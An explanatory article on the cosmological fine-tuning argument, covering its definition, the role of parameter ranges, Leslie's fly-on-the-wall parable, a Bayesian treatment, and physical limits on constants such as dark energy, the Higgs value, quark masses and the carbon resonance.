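# The Fine-Tuning Argument: Why a Universe with Observers Is Thought to Need Explaining

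## What the fine-tuning argument says

The fine-tuning argument, in the philosophy of physics, starts with calculations about universes that have the same laws as ours but different values for certain numbers, such as the mass of the electron or the strength of gravity. Physicists find that in many of these universes, matter would never form stars, complex molecules or anything else that could make up an observer. Supporters of the argument conclude that it is remarkable that our universe has values that permit observers, and that this needs an explanation other than chance. Some propose a designer, some propose many universes with differing values, and others expect a future physical theory to account for the numbers. Opponents reply that the numbers may be a brute fact, meaning one with no explanation.

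Arguments of this kind go back about a century. In 1913 the chemist Lawrence Henderson published *The Fitness of the Environment*, on how closely life depends on the properties of water and other conditions on Earth. Arguments about the constants of physics came later. Paul Dirac had inferred from a coincidence between enormous ratios that gravity changes as the universe ages. In 1961 the physicist Robert Dicke replied, as the philosopher John Leslie recounts in *Anthropic Prediction*, that observers can exist only while stars like the Sun are burning, and that they would then see the coincidence even if gravity never changed. In 1974 Brandon Carter named the idea behind such reasoning the "anthropic principle" and applied it to the constants themselves. In 1979 Bernard Carr and Martin Rees surveyed in *Nature* how the main structures of the physical world depend on a few constants. Leslie's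 book *Universes* (1989) set out the philosophical argument at length, with parables that philosophers still use.

### Laws, initial conditions and free parameters

A physical model has three parts, as Lewis, Barnes and Goff (2025) explain in *Cosmological fine-tuning*. The laws are usually differential equations, which describe how a system changes. The initial conditions describe the state from which it starts. To predict the next solar eclipse, an astronomer needs the law of gravitation and also the positions, velocities and masses of the Sun, Earth, Moon and planets at some one moment. The remaining part consists of free parameters, plain numbers that appear in the equations and that nobody can calculate from those equations. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, fixes how the pull between two bodies falls off with distance, but only measurement can supply the gravitational constant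 *G*, which sets how strong the pull is. When free parameters appear in the deepest theories available, physicists call them constants of nature. No known theory requires the proton to be 1,836.15 times as heavy as the electron, to take an example from Hincks (2025), in *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?*

Physicists routinely vary a model's free parameters, because they consider a model weaker if it fits the data for only a narrow range of values. About fifty years ago they began to do the same with the constants of nature, asking what a universe with the same laws but different constants would be like.

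Changing a constant does not always produce a different universe. The speed of light is 299,792,458 in metres per second and 1 in light-years per year, so its numerical value depends on the choice of units. If every length in the universe doubled overnight, including rulers and atoms, and everything else changed in step, no measurement could reveal it. Lewis and colleagues therefore leave out *G*, *c* (the speed of light), *ħ* (Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects) and *k* (Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy), because these four serve to set up units of mass, time, distance and temperature. They write that altering one of these would only produce a scale model of our universe that nobody could tell from the original.

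A change that matters physically has to show up in a dimensionless number, one in which all the units cancel. The best-known example is the fine-structure constant, α = *e*²/*ħc*, where *e* is the electron's charge. It measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137 in any system of units. In George Gamow's stories, a bank clerk named Mr Tompkins visits worlds where the speed of light is low enough to notice. *Trialogue on the number of fundamental constants* argues that such worlds differ from ours in their value of α, although the stories seem to change only *c*. Similarly, "stronger gravity" means a larger value of a ratio such as *Gm*²/*ħc*, where *m* is the mass of the proton. Barnes (2012), in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life*, gives this ratio as about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹.

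Lewis and colleagues count thirty-one parameters in the standard models of physics, twenty-five in particle physics and six in cosmology. For convenience, the count includes both constants and initial conditions, such as the size of the density ripples in the early universe. Burov and Tsvelik (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology*, put the number of dimensionless constants at about thirty and add that only about a dozen of them enter the known constraints on life. A deeper theory might reduce both counts by deriving several of these numbers from fewer. *Computational and Biological Analogies for Understanding Fine-Tuned Parameters in Physics* (2010) points out that some of the "constants" change with the energy at which one measures them. For example, α is about 1/137 at low energies but closer to 1/128 in high-energy collisions.

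The possible combinations of parameter values make up a parameter space, with one dimension for each parameter. Each point represents a possible universe with our laws, and one of them represents our own universe.

### The definition, and why it needs a range

Barnes states fine-tuning as the claim that, in the set of possible laws, parameters and initial conditions, only a very small subset permits life to evolve. Barnes concedes that this needs refinement, because it leaves open what belongs to the set of possibilities, how to measure the subset's size, and what counts as life.

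Fine-tuning can be defined more exactly relative to a range *R* of parameter values. Let *L* be the life-permitting region, the part of *R* whose universes could contain observers. Our universe is fine-tuned for observers, relative to *R*, if its own values lie in *L* and *L* fills only a very small fraction of *R*. Most authors write "life" or "intelligent life" instead of "observers", and what counts as an observer is a separate question. The definition sets no threshold for "very small". Elliott Sober, a critic of the argument quoted in Fumagalli's *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* (2025), calls the difference between narrow and wide ranges "a matter of degree".

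A toy diagram with two parameters, *x* and *y*, shows how much depends on *R*. Suppose observers are possible only when *x* and *y* both lie between 1 and 2. The life-permitting region is then a square of area 1, and its share of the diagram depends on where the axes start and end.

| Range for both *x* and *y* | Share of the diagram that permits observers |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 0 to 10 | 1 in 100 |
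| 0 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 to 1,000, with equal space for each factor of ten | about 1 in 400 |

The physics is the same in every row, but someone could pick the first row to deny fine-tuning or the third to assert it. The last row has the same upper limits as the third and differs mainly in its logarithmic scale, which changes the share by a factor of about 2,500.

Barnes calls shrinking the axes the "cheap-binoculars fallacy", after the advice to save money on binoculars by standing closer to the object. If a dart lands three millimetres from the centre of a dartboard, it proves little that it could have landed twice as far out and still scored a bullseye. The fair comparison is with the whole area where the dart could have landed. The point is sound, but while anyone can see the wall around a dartboard, physicists have to argue for the limits on the constants. For particle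 masses they often stop at the Planck scale, the energy at which gravity and quantum mechanics must come together, though Hincks considers it unclear whether that is the right limit. If there are no limits, every finite region has a share of zero, which is a problem for anyone who wants to turn shares into probabilities.

The shape of the life-permitting region also matters. The particle physicist Victor Stenger objected that believers in fine-tuning change one parameter and hold the rest fixed, when changing a second might compensate for the first. Suppose observers need only the right ratio of *y* to *x*, to within one per cent. The life-permitting region is then a thin wedge that widens from the corner of the diagram. If the axes grow from 10 to 1,000, the wedge grows with them and still fills about one hundredth of the diagram. Barnes accepts that such a wedge contains many more universes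 than the one-parameter test would find, but points out that the barren area has grown in proportion. Barnes adds that published studies rarely find a single wedge, because a universe has to meet several independent conditions at once, and each one rules out part of what the others allow.

Hincks reproduces one of Barnes's diagrams of real parameters, with the strength of electromagnetism along one axis and the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's along the other. Colours mark the areas where something essential, such as stable stars, complex molecules or hydrogen, could not exist. Our universe lies in the small white patch that remains near the corner.

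### What fine-tuning is not

Fine-tuning is different from sensitivity, though the two are easily confused. A universe is sensitive to a parameter if a small change in the value makes a large difference. Suppose a diagram of the possible values of *x* is divided into thin black and white stripes of equal width, and observers are possible only in the white stripes. A slight change in *x* is then enough to rule out observers, but *x* is not fine-tuned, because half of the diagram permits them. A parameter can also be fine-tuned without being sensitive. According to Lewis and colleagues, dark energy, the energy of empty space that speeds up the expansion of the universe, could be ten or a hundred times as dense and still allow stars and life. They nevertheless count it as fine-tuned because the density that physicists expect from quantum theory is about 10¹²⁰ times the actual value.

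Particle physicists also use the term "fine-tuning" for how sensitive a prediction is to a parameter. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) examines one measure of this sensitivity, Δ, which is the proportional change in the predicted amount of dark matter in the universe divided by the proportional change in a parameter. Shifting the parameter by a fraction of about (ln 2)/Δ doubles or halves the prediction, so if Δ is 10,000, a shift of seven parts in 100,000 is enough. The paper argues that a large Δ shows that a measurement of dark matter fixes the parameter sharply, but is no evidence about whether a universe with that parameter value is improbable.

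A fine-tuned universe also does not have to be the best possible one for life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fine-Tuning* summarises work by the astrophysicist Fred Adams, who argues that life might have had more opportunities if gravity had been slightly weaker, the strong nuclear force slightly stronger and the ripples in the early universe larger. The universe could still be fine-tuned if Adams is right, because its physical values can fall within the tiny range that permits life without being the most favourable values in that range. Evidence that most of space is hostile to life therefore does not count against fine-tuning in this sense.

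The adaptation of organisms is a different subject again. An animal's eye works only if many details of its structure are right, and biologists explain the fit between eye and task by natural selection. Selection acts on populations that reproduce with variation, and it can begin only where there is already stable matter and a lasting source of energy. The constants have to be suitable before any of that starts. (The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed a kind of natural selection among universes, but that is a hypothesis about many universes and no part of biology.)

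Finally, although the phrase suggests a designer, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that the term does not require one. It illustrates the general idea of fine-tuning with a mobile phone, and engineers did choose the size and material of the phone's parts. But people who deny that anyone designed the universe can accept that it is fine-tuned, and many physicists do.

### The fly on the wall

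The only universes that physicists have explored in any detail have the same laws as ours, or nearly the same, with different constants. Nobody has surveyed all the logically possible universes, and universes with observers may be common among them. One might therefore conclude that the calculations show nothing of interest.

Leslie answers with a parable. A bullet hits a fly on an otherwise empty stretch of wall. An onlooker will suspect that a marksman fired it or that many bullets are hitting the wall. The onlooker can suspect this without counting the flies on distant parts of the wall, even if they are so crowded there that a stray shot could hardly miss. Rolston (1991), reviewing *Universes*, describes a version with a dart, and Leslie (1988), in *The Prerequisites of Life in Our Universe*, tells it with a wasp and explains what each part represents. The insect stands for a small window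 of suitable constants. The bare wall around it stands for what Leslie calls the "local area", the possible universes with basic laws like ours but different force strengths, particle masses and expansion speeds. The parable's point would still hold if there were a second or third small window nearby.

"The life-permitting region is narrow" can mean narrow within the neighbourhood that physicists have examined, which they can support with calculations. It can also mean narrow among all possibilities, for which nobody has comparable evidence. Barnes thinks it plausible that most sets of laws would produce nothing interesting, but warns that it is unclear how to make such a claim precise.

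Critics doubt that the narrower claim is enough. One contributor to the website Internet Infidels describes the wall as dark except where a flashlight falls on it, and asks how a conclusion can carry weight if it ignores so much relevant information. The objection is fair if the question is how likely a stray bullet was to hit any fly at all. If flies cover half of the wall, that chance is one in two. But the onlooker also knows that the bullet landed in the bare area, and given that, its chance of hitting the one fly there was small, however many flies sit elsewhere. The parable therefore supports an argument about the constants that takes the laws as given. It does not help explain why the bullet landed in the bare area, which corresponds to why the laws are of a kind that permits observers for so few values of the constants.

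### The argument in premises

Fumagalli sets out the argument in the three premises and conclusion below. In them, "chance hypothesis" means the view that there is one universe and that nothing favoured life-permitting values of its parameters.

1. The universe is fine-tuned for observers.
2. Fine-tuning is far more probable if the chance hypothesis is false than if it is true.
3. If both of these hold, we should reject the chance hypothesis and look for some other explanation.
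4. So we should reject the chance hypothesis and look for some other explanation.

The alternatives to chance involve a designer, many universes, or physical laws that nobody has yet thought of. Fumagalli does not choose among them, and the argument's conclusion does not support one over another. An alternative can still include chance processes, since many universes might receive their constants at random. But all the alternatives rule out the possibility that a single universe came to have suitable constants by luck alone.

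Authors disagree about which fact is the evidence. Some treat the narrowness of the life-permitting range as background knowledge, and take as their evidence that the actual constants fall inside it. Fumagalli objects that everybody already knew the constants permit life, since people exist. Physicists were surprised to discover that observers can exist only if the constants fall within such a narrow range, and Fumagalli counts that discovery as the evidence.

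Premise 1 depends mostly on physics. The main question is how far the constants could change before complex structure disappears. The premise also depends on what counts as an observer, because a broader definition enlarges the life-permitting region, and on whether the laws and constants could have been different at all. If only one set of values is possible, the range of possible values contains only those of our universe.

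Premise 2 compares two probabilities, and critics doubt both. It is unclear in what sense a life-permitting universe is improbable on the chance hypothesis, since nobody has a record of how often universes permit life. Critics also object that no one could observe a universe without observers, so we were bound to observe a life-permitting one whether or not the chance hypothesis is true. The probability on the rival hypotheses is also in doubt, because it is unclear whether a designer would be likely to want observers, or whether the existence of other universes makes this one any more likely to permit them.

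Premise 3 moves from probabilities to what one ought to believe. Improbable things happen constantly, and most of them need no explanation. For example, any particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses is extremely improbable in advance. Defending the premise therefore requires an account of when an improbable fact does need explaining, and a reason to think that the existence of observers is such a fact. Fumagalli answers several objections to this step, including that explanation has to stop somewhere and may as well stop at the constants, and that nobody can test the proposed alternatives. Calculating the strength of the evidence reveals another weakness in Premise 3.

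### Weighing evidence with Bayes's rule

The two probabilities in premise 2 are likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence assuming the hypothesis is true. It differs from the probability of the hypothesis itself, and calculating that from the likelihood also requires a prior probability, which is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered.

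Bayes's rule connects them. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, the probability of *H* given *E* is

Pr(*H* | *E*) = Pr(*H*) × Pr(*E* | *H*) / Pr(*E*).

Write this once for a rival *A* and once for the chance hypothesis *C*, and divide the first equation by the second. The term Pr(*E*), which is often the hardest to estimate, cancels. What remains is the rule in its odds form:

Pr(*A* | *E*) / Pr(*C* | *E*) = [Pr(*A*) / Pr(*C*)] × [Pr(*E* | *A*) / Pr(*E* | *C*)].

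In words, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose someone thinks a rival hypothesis is far-fetched and gives it odds of 1 to 1,000 relative to chance. Suppose also that fine-tuning has a probability of 0.1 if the rival is true and one in a million if chance is. Fine-tuning is then 100,000 times as likely under the rival as under chance. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the rival. If these are the only two hypotheses, the rival's probability has risen from about 0.1 per cent to about 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Fumagalli holds that the argument does not need precise ones, and interprets its probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, not as physical chances.

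The same evidence would not have persuaded a more sceptical person. With prior odds of 1 to 10 million, the ratio of 100,000 gives posterior odds of only 1 to 100, so chance remains the more probable explanation. Premise 3 therefore needs qualifying, because it covers likelihoods but not priors. Fumagalli gives the example of a fair-looking die that lands on six ten times in a row, which has a probability of about one in 60 million. An invisible magician who wanted that result would make it certain, but no sensible person would conclude that there is a magician, because the prior probability of one is too low. The prior probability of a loaded die is much higher. Fumagalli therefore requires rival explanations to be plausible at first sight, and much of the dispute over design and many universes is about whether they meet this requirement. The philosopher Robin Collins, who defends the argument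 for design, makes the more modest claim, in an exchange published by Internet Infidels, that a comparison of likelihoods can show that fine-tuning is significant evidence for theism without showing that theism is likely to be true.

Priors also enter premise 2, because "the chance hypothesis is false" covers many different rivals. Fumagalli writes in a footnote that each rival taken singly makes fine-tuning less probable than all of them do together. This cannot be right for rivals that exclude one another. The likelihood of the whole group is the average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by their prior probabilities, so it cannot be higher than all of them. If the group consisted almost entirely of rivals with no tendency to produce observers, it might make fine-tuning little more probable than chance does. But if chance gives fine-tuning a probability of one in a million, a single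 rival with a likelihood of 0.1 and a thousandth of the group's prior probability is enough to make fine-tuning a hundred times more probable under the group than under chance.

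## How far the constants could change before complex structure disappears

The claim that our universe is fine-tuned for observers depends on calculations about other possible universes. Nobody can simulate these in full, so physicists use simplified models to ask whether a universe would contain what observers seem to need, such as stable atomic nuclei, long-lived stars and planets. Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, calls a universe viable if it has these structures, and assumes that observers of some kind will follow, whether "mice or dolphins or androids". This leaves open whether minds need complex structure at all, but it gives physicists specific structures to check for.

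Five cases come up most often. Masses and energies below are in electronvolts (eV), the unit particle physicists use for both. The abbreviations keV, MeV and GeV mean thousands, millions and billions of electronvolts.

### The cosmological constant

The cosmological constant is the simplest form of dark energy, with a density that stays the same as space expands. Matter thins out, so even a tiny amount of dark energy eventually dominates and makes the expansion accelerate. Galaxies grow from regions slightly denser than average, where gravity slows the expansion, halts it and pulls the matter together. This has to happen before acceleration takes over, because regions that have not collapsed by then never will.

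In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg turned this into an upper limit. Adams gives an early version, which requires that quasars, the bright cores of young galaxies, can form by the time the universe is a little under a fifth of its present size:

ρ_Λ < (500/729) × ρ_eq × *Q*³.

Here ρ_Λ is the density of dark energy, ρ_eq is the density of the universe when matter and radiation contributed equally to it, and *Q* is the relative size of the ripples in the early universe. With *Q* at 10⁻⁵, the limit is about 200 times the actual density of dark energy. Weinberg published his argument a decade before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

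Later simulations, which include gas and stars, show star formation declining gradually as the cosmological constant increases, with no sharp cutoff. In *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant with EAGLE Simulations* (2018), Luke Barnes and colleagues simulated universes in which the constant was up to 300 times its actual value. Even a tenfold increase had only a small effect on star formation, which in our universe peaked before the expansion began to accelerate.

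If the cosmological constant were zero, structures could still form and could keep growing for longer. A negative value would make the universe collapse. If observers need the universe to last at least a billion years, the magnitude of a negative value can be at most about 100 times that of the actual value.

These limits apply when every other parameter is fixed, and the upper one depends heavily on that condition. It is proportional to *Q*³, so ripples ten times as large allow a thousand times as much dark energy. Adams finds that the dark energy density could be about 10¹⁰ times its actual value with the largest tolerable ripples, and about 10²² times with much more ordinary matter per particle of light as well. Galaxies in the most extreme of these universes would be so dense that planets could keep safe orbits only in the outer parts.

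Dark energy may not be constant. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy has weakened in recent cosmic history. The significance was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data the team included, and physicists usually require five to announce a discovery. Even if dark energy has weakened, the fine-tuning case barely changes, because Weinberg's limit concerns the density while galaxies are forming and leaves room for a factor of hundreds, far more than the reported change. Theorists would then have to explain a density that is both small and changing.

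### The Higgs field's average value

The Higgs field fills all of space, and particles such as electrons and quarks have mass because they interact with it. Its average value is 246 GeV. If that value doubled, these particles would become twice as heavy. The masses of protons and neutrons would change much less, because most of their mass comes from the energy of the strong force inside them, so the parts of an atom would not all become heavier in proportion.

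What matters most is the small difference between the two. A neutron is 1.29 MeV heavier than a proton, so a free neutron decays into a proton within minutes. Inside a nucleus, the energy that binds the particles together, typically up to about 10 MeV for each, prevents the decay. The difference has two parts. The quarks' masses make the neutron heavier, and the proton's electric charge offsets some of this. Calculations that Adams cites put the first part at about 2.5 times the second, which works out at roughly 2.15 MeV and 0.86 MeV. Only the first grows with the Higgs value. At *s* times the actual value, the difference is therefore about

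2.15 *s* − 0.86 MeV.

At *s* = 5 this comes to 9.9 MeV, about as much as the binding energy. Neutrons then decay even inside nuclei, and hydrogen is the only element left. Adams also gives an upper limit of about five. Lewis and colleagues point out that such a universe would have one stable chemical compound, molecular hydrogen, while a database of compounds known in our universe lists 119 million. If *s* falls to about one half, a neutron outweighs a proton by less than the mass of an electron. A hydrogen atom can then turn into a neutron by absorbing its own electron, leaving the universe with no atoms.

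The window therefore runs from about half the actual value to five times it, if the force strengths and the ratios between particle masses stay the same. The lower figure is a rough estimate, but the failures on both sides would be severe for any form of life, because nothing could be built from neutrons alone and very little from hydrogen.

*Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life* (Meißner, Metsch and Meyer, 2025) gives a much narrower range for the Higgs value, from 0.02 to 0.07 per cent below its actual value. Within this range, the predicted amount of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, left from the first minutes after the Big Bang matches what astronomers measure. The range is not a limit on life, and it even excludes the actual value, which certainly permits observers.

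### The masses of the up quark, down quark and electron

The ratios between particle masses matter too. A proton contains two up quarks and one down quark, and a neutron contains one up and two down. The up quark has a mass of about 2.3 MeV, the down quark 4.8 MeV and the electron 0.5 MeV.

If the down quark alone were lighter by about 1 MeV, hydrogen atoms would turn into neutrons, so our universe is close to this limit. If it were about three times as heavy, neutrons would decay inside nuclei. The up quark could be almost massless and complex structure would survive, but an increase of about 1 MeV would again destroy hydrogen. A much larger gap between the two quarks' masses would replace protons and neutrons with a particle built from three identical quarks. According to Lewis and colleagues, this particle would not stick to anything, including others of its kind.

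The first upper limit on the electron's mass also comes from hydrogen. If the quarks keep their masses, an electron more than about 2.5 times as heavy would exceed the 1.29 MeV mass difference between the neutron and the proton, making hydrogen unstable. The limit from chemistry is looser. Solids and large molecules need nuclei that stay in place while electrons move around them, and Adams takes this to require an electron lighter than 1/81 of a proton, or about 23 times its actual mass. If the electron were several thousand times lighter than it is, Adams's formulas for stars imply that no star of any mass could burn.

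The masses can vary more when they change together. Adams varies both quark masses and keeps the electron's mass at a fixed fraction of the down quark's. If the up quark is light, the down quark's mass can be between 0.4 and 2.7 times its actual value, a range of about a factor of seven, while the up quark's mass can vary over several powers of ten. Earlier studies found a smaller allowed region because they also required deuterium to be bound and a pair of protons to be unbound. Adams drops both requirements because stars can work without them.

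### The carbon resonance in stars

Stars make carbon from helium in two steps. First, two helium nuclei fuse into beryllium-8, which decays after about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. In a hot, dense core, collisions replace the beryllium nuclei as fast as they decay, so a few are always present. Occasionally a third helium nucleus hits one of them and forms carbon-12.

This would happen too rarely to account for the carbon we see if the carbon nucleus did not have an excited state at almost the right energy. The astronomer Fred Hoyle predicted the state in the early 1950s for this reason, and experimenters then found it. It lies 379 keV above the energy of three separate helium nuclei. Physicists call this difference *E*_R, and Lähde, Meißner and Epelbaum (2019), in *An update on fine-tunings in the triple-alpha process*, explain why it matters so much. The reaction rate is proportional to

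exp(−*E*_R / *kT*),

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 100 million degrees, *kT* is about 8.6 keV. Raising *E*_R by 100 keV at that temperature multiplies the exponential factor by e⁻¹¹·⁶, which cuts the rate about 100,000-fold.

A real star would contract and heat up until helium burned fast enough to support it. Carbon is then lost in the next reaction, because at the higher temperature carbon nuclei absorb further helium nuclei and become oxygen almost as soon as they form. A lower resonance has the opposite effect, leaving more carbon and less oxygen.

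In 2000 Heinz Oberhummer and colleagues modelled stars with such changes and concluded that changing the strong force by more than 0.5 per cent, or the electric force by more than 4 per cent, would remove nearly all the carbon or nearly all the oxygen. Newer models allow larger changes. In those that Adams reviews, stars still produce carbon when the resonance is anywhere from 300 keV lower to about 500 keV higher, though oxygen becomes scarce when it is more than about 280 keV higher. Meißner and colleagues give the range as 300 keV in either direction for stars with few heavy elements, and 150 keV for stars with as many as the Sun.

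All these models change the resonance energy directly and leave the rest of nuclear physics unchanged. In reality, that energy follows from the quark masses and the strengths of the forces, which affect every nucleus. Meißner and colleagues translate the energy limits into a change of less than 7.5 per cent in the fine-structure constant. For the quark masses, the limit is somewhere between 0.4 and 5 per cent, because physicists do not know exactly how the short-range force between protons and neutrons depends on those masses. Earlier work had allowed for the possibility that the quark masses make almost no difference here. Lähde and colleagues find that newer data count against this, but they also describe the underlying calculations as highly controversial, since rival groups get contradictory results. The step from carbon to oxygen has been studied even less, and *Fine-tunings in radiative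 α-particle capture on 12C at astrophysical energies* (2026) notes that little is known about its sensitivity to the constants.

Adams doubts that the case shows much fine-tuning. The energy levels of carbon are about 3 MeV apart, so there is roughly a one in four chance that some level falls inside a window 0.8 MeV wide. Beryllium-8 also misses being stable by only 92 keV. If it were stable, stars could store it and turn it into carbon later, without the resonance. This second point applies only to a slightly stronger nuclear force, which would make beryllium-8 stable. A weaker force would make it less stable and also raise the resonance. Also, nobody knows how much carbon life needs. Relative to oxygen, the Earth has at least fifty times less carbon than the solar system as a whole.

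### The ripples in the early universe, and Penrose's number

Shortly after the Big Bang, the density of the universe varied from place to place by about two parts in 100,000. Gravity has since turned these variations into galaxies.

With ripples smaller than about one part in a million, gas would collect late and stay too thin to cool and form stars, and dark energy would have time to pull it apart. Larger ripples produce galaxies earlier, while the universe is denser. A galaxy's density grows as the cube of the ripple size, *Q*, so ripples ten times as large make galaxies a thousand times as dense. Stars then pass close to one another and can pull planets out of their orbits. An early estimate found that these encounters would become a serious problem at about ten times the actual *Q*. Adams reports a later calculation that allowed for the thin outskirts of galaxies and the high speed of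 the passing stars, which gives them less time to disturb a planet. In that calculation, more than a tenth of planetary systems survived over most of the range. Adams puts the upper limit at about one part in a hundred, where black holes begin to swallow much of the matter.

This window covers four powers of ten, if the density of dark energy and the mix of matter and radiation stay the same. Near its upper end, starlight in some parts of a galaxy would be as bright as daylight on Earth. Planets there could be warm enough for liquid water in almost any orbit, so such a universe might have more habitable planets than ours.

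The largest number in this literature also concerns the early universe. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Roger Penrose estimated that only one in 10 to the power of 10¹²³ possible initial states is as orderly as the one our universe started from. This figure is a share of phase space, the set of all states a physical system could be in, rather than a range of values for a constant. Penrose worked out the entropy, a measure of disorder, that the matter in the observable universe would have if it all fell into a single black hole. This is about 10¹²³, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with entropy. Observers might need only one orderly region the size of a galaxy or smaller, and far more initial states contain such a region, so the share of states that permit observers could be much larger than Penrose's figure.

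### Two ways to measure a window

The most dramatic numbers in the debate come from comparing a window with a theoretical maximum. The Higgs value can vary by a factor of about ten, but Lewis and colleagues calculate that this window covers less than one part in 10¹⁶ of all values up to the Planck scale, about 10¹⁹ GeV. On a logarithmic scale, which gives equal space to each factor of ten, the same window would take up about one of the nineteen steps between 1 GeV and the Planck scale. Which scale to use, and whether a small share means a small probability, are questions about probability, not nuclear physics.

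The figure of 10¹²⁰ for dark energy also depends on an assumption, that quantum theory holds up to the Planck scale. If physicists count only the energies at which they have tested the theory, the mismatch shrinks to about 10⁵⁴, according to Adams. Its size also depends on whether they compare densities or energies. The density is the fourth power of an energy, so a gap of about 120 powers of ten in density is a gap of about 30 in energy.

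Adams calls cases like dark energy "hierarchical" fine-tuning, because the parameter can vary widely but must stay far below the value that theory suggests. The carbon resonance is the best candidate for "sensitive" fine-tuning, where a change of a few per cent matters. Adams concludes that our universe shows more hierarchical than sensitive fine-tuning.

Adams compares the windows with a radio dial to show how wide they are. Finding an FM station takes a precision of about one part in 500, while most of the constants can change by a factor of ten or more. Barnes's dartboard objection applies here, because Adams measures each window against our own value, which is bound to lie inside it. But Adams does not deny the hierarchies. The electric force between two protons is about 10³⁶ times as strong as gravity, and Adams estimates that viable universes need a ratio of at least about 10³².

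### Stars that work without familiar nuclear physics

Some of the best-known limits have turned out to be wrong. Many authors wrote that if the strong force were about 15 per cent stronger, pairs of protons would stick together and stars would burn out too quickly for life. Fusion in the Sun is slow because it needs the weak nuclear force to turn a proton into a neutron. If two protons could stick together directly, the reaction would be roughly 10¹⁸ times as effective.

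Adams explains that stars would survive this because a star burns only as fast as it must to support itself against gravity. If its fuel reacts more easily, the core settles at a lower temperature, about one million degrees compared with the Sun's 15 million. The reaction rate depends so steeply on temperature that this drop offsets the enormous increase in reactivity. The smallest stars would still shine for trillions of years.

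If the strong force were weaker by a similar amount, deuterium would fall apart, removing the first step on the usual route from hydrogen to heavier elements. Stars could still shine for a time just by contracting. They could also burn hydrogen with the help of carbon, even if only a trace were present. The first heavy elements could come from the explosions of massive stars.

The most drastic proposal removes the weak force altogether. Lewis and colleagues write that without it, protons in stars would bounce off one another instead of fusing. *A Universe without Weak Interactions* (2006), by Roni Harnik, Graham Kribs and Gilad Perez, describes a universe that avoids this problem. Neutrons there never decay, so stars can burn deuterium left over from the Big Bang. However, the Big Bang could turn nearly everything into helium, leaving no hydrogen for water. Having less matter per particle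 of light prevents this, and Adams calculates that about 150 times less would leave as much hydrogen as our universe has. Evan Grohs, Alex Howe and Adams studied such universes further in 2018 and also found them potentially habitable. Burov and Tsvelik consider it still debatable whether life could exist without the weak force.

A universe with no weak force is more than a small variation on ours, so it is like a second fly elsewhere on the wall in Leslie's parable, which the argument allows for. But it shows how easily physicists can overlook a viable universe that works differently from our own. Physicists derive most published limits by asking when a process that matters in our universe would fail, and this method cannot reveal what might replace that process.

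### Changing several constants at once

Stenger objected that proponents of fine-tuning vary one constant while holding the others fixed. The case of dark energy partly supports his objection, since the upper limit on its density rises from about 200 times the actual value to 10²² times when two other parameters also change.

The electron's mass illustrates Barnes's reply that a universe has to meet all the conditions for complex structure at once. Chemistry would still work if the electron were 23 times as heavy, but with the actual quark masses, a much smaller increase would eliminate hydrogen.

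Studies that vary several parameters support both men in part. Adams plots the fine-structure constant against the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, and applies conditions from chemistry, stars and galaxies. The region that meets them all is roughly a triangle, about four powers of ten along each side, which is much larger than tests of single constants suggest. For dark energy, however, even an increase by a factor of 10²² leaves the density about 100 powers of ten below the Planck value. Stenger claims that most universes with our laws would contain some form of life. This is true only if the ranges that allow life are wide and the possible values don't extend far beyond them. Calculations about stars and nuclei cannot show how far the possible values extend.

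### Counting constraints against constants

Burov and Tsvelik ask how likely it is that any values of the constants would permit life, given how many conditions life requires and how few constants there are to adjust. They do not measure how wide the range of such values is.

Their method comes from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 about random inequalities. Suppose there are *v* adjustable numbers and *r* conditions, and each condition rules out a randomly chosen half of the possibilities. The probability that some choice of the numbers satisfies all the conditions is

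*P*(*r*, *v*) = 2^−(*r*−1) × [C(*r*−1, 0) + C(*r*−1, 1) + … + C(*r*−1, *v*−1)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With one adjustable number this is easy to check. Each condition requires the number to be either positive or negative, as if by the toss of a coin, and a solution exists only if all *r* tosses agree. The probability of that is 2^−(*r*−1). In general, the probability is one half when there are twice as many conditions as numbers, and for large systems it falls quickly beyond that point.

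Burov and Tsvelik first apply the formula to a published diagram with nine conditions on the masses of the up and down quarks. If only those two masses can vary, the probability of a solution is 9/256, or 3.5 per cent. But the conditions also involve four other constants, and if these can vary too, the formula gives about 86 per cent. For physics and cosmology as a whole, they suspect that the conditions far outnumber the dozen or so relevant constants, but they offer this only as a hypothesis because there is no agreed list to count.

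Burov and Tsvelik's main result is about chemistry. In suitable units, the equation that governs electrons in light atoms has, to a good approximation, no adjustable constants. Mathematics then fixes the relative strengths and lengths of chemical bonds and the angles between them. The only number left to adjust is the temperature relative to the energy of a typical bond. Burov and Tsvelik list 28 kinds of bond and weaker attraction among hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. Each must have suitable properties, and they estimate that this amounts to about a hundred conditions. With one adjustable number, the probability of satisfying them all is 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 10⁻³⁰. They conclude that the form of the laws, and not just the values of the constants, is remarkably suited to life.

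The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent and that life needs all of them. The second assumption is doubtful, because the list describes organisms that evolved to use the available bonds. Burov and Tsvelik answer that adaptation would have to cut the number of conditions more than tenfold to change their conclusion. They deal separately with the objection that life could have used four other elements, and reply that a million possible sets make little difference to a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The two objections are much stronger together. If adaptation cut the hundred conditions fivefold, to twenty, the probability for one set of elements would be about one in 500,000, and at least one of a million sets would probably be suitable, if the sets can count as independent trials.

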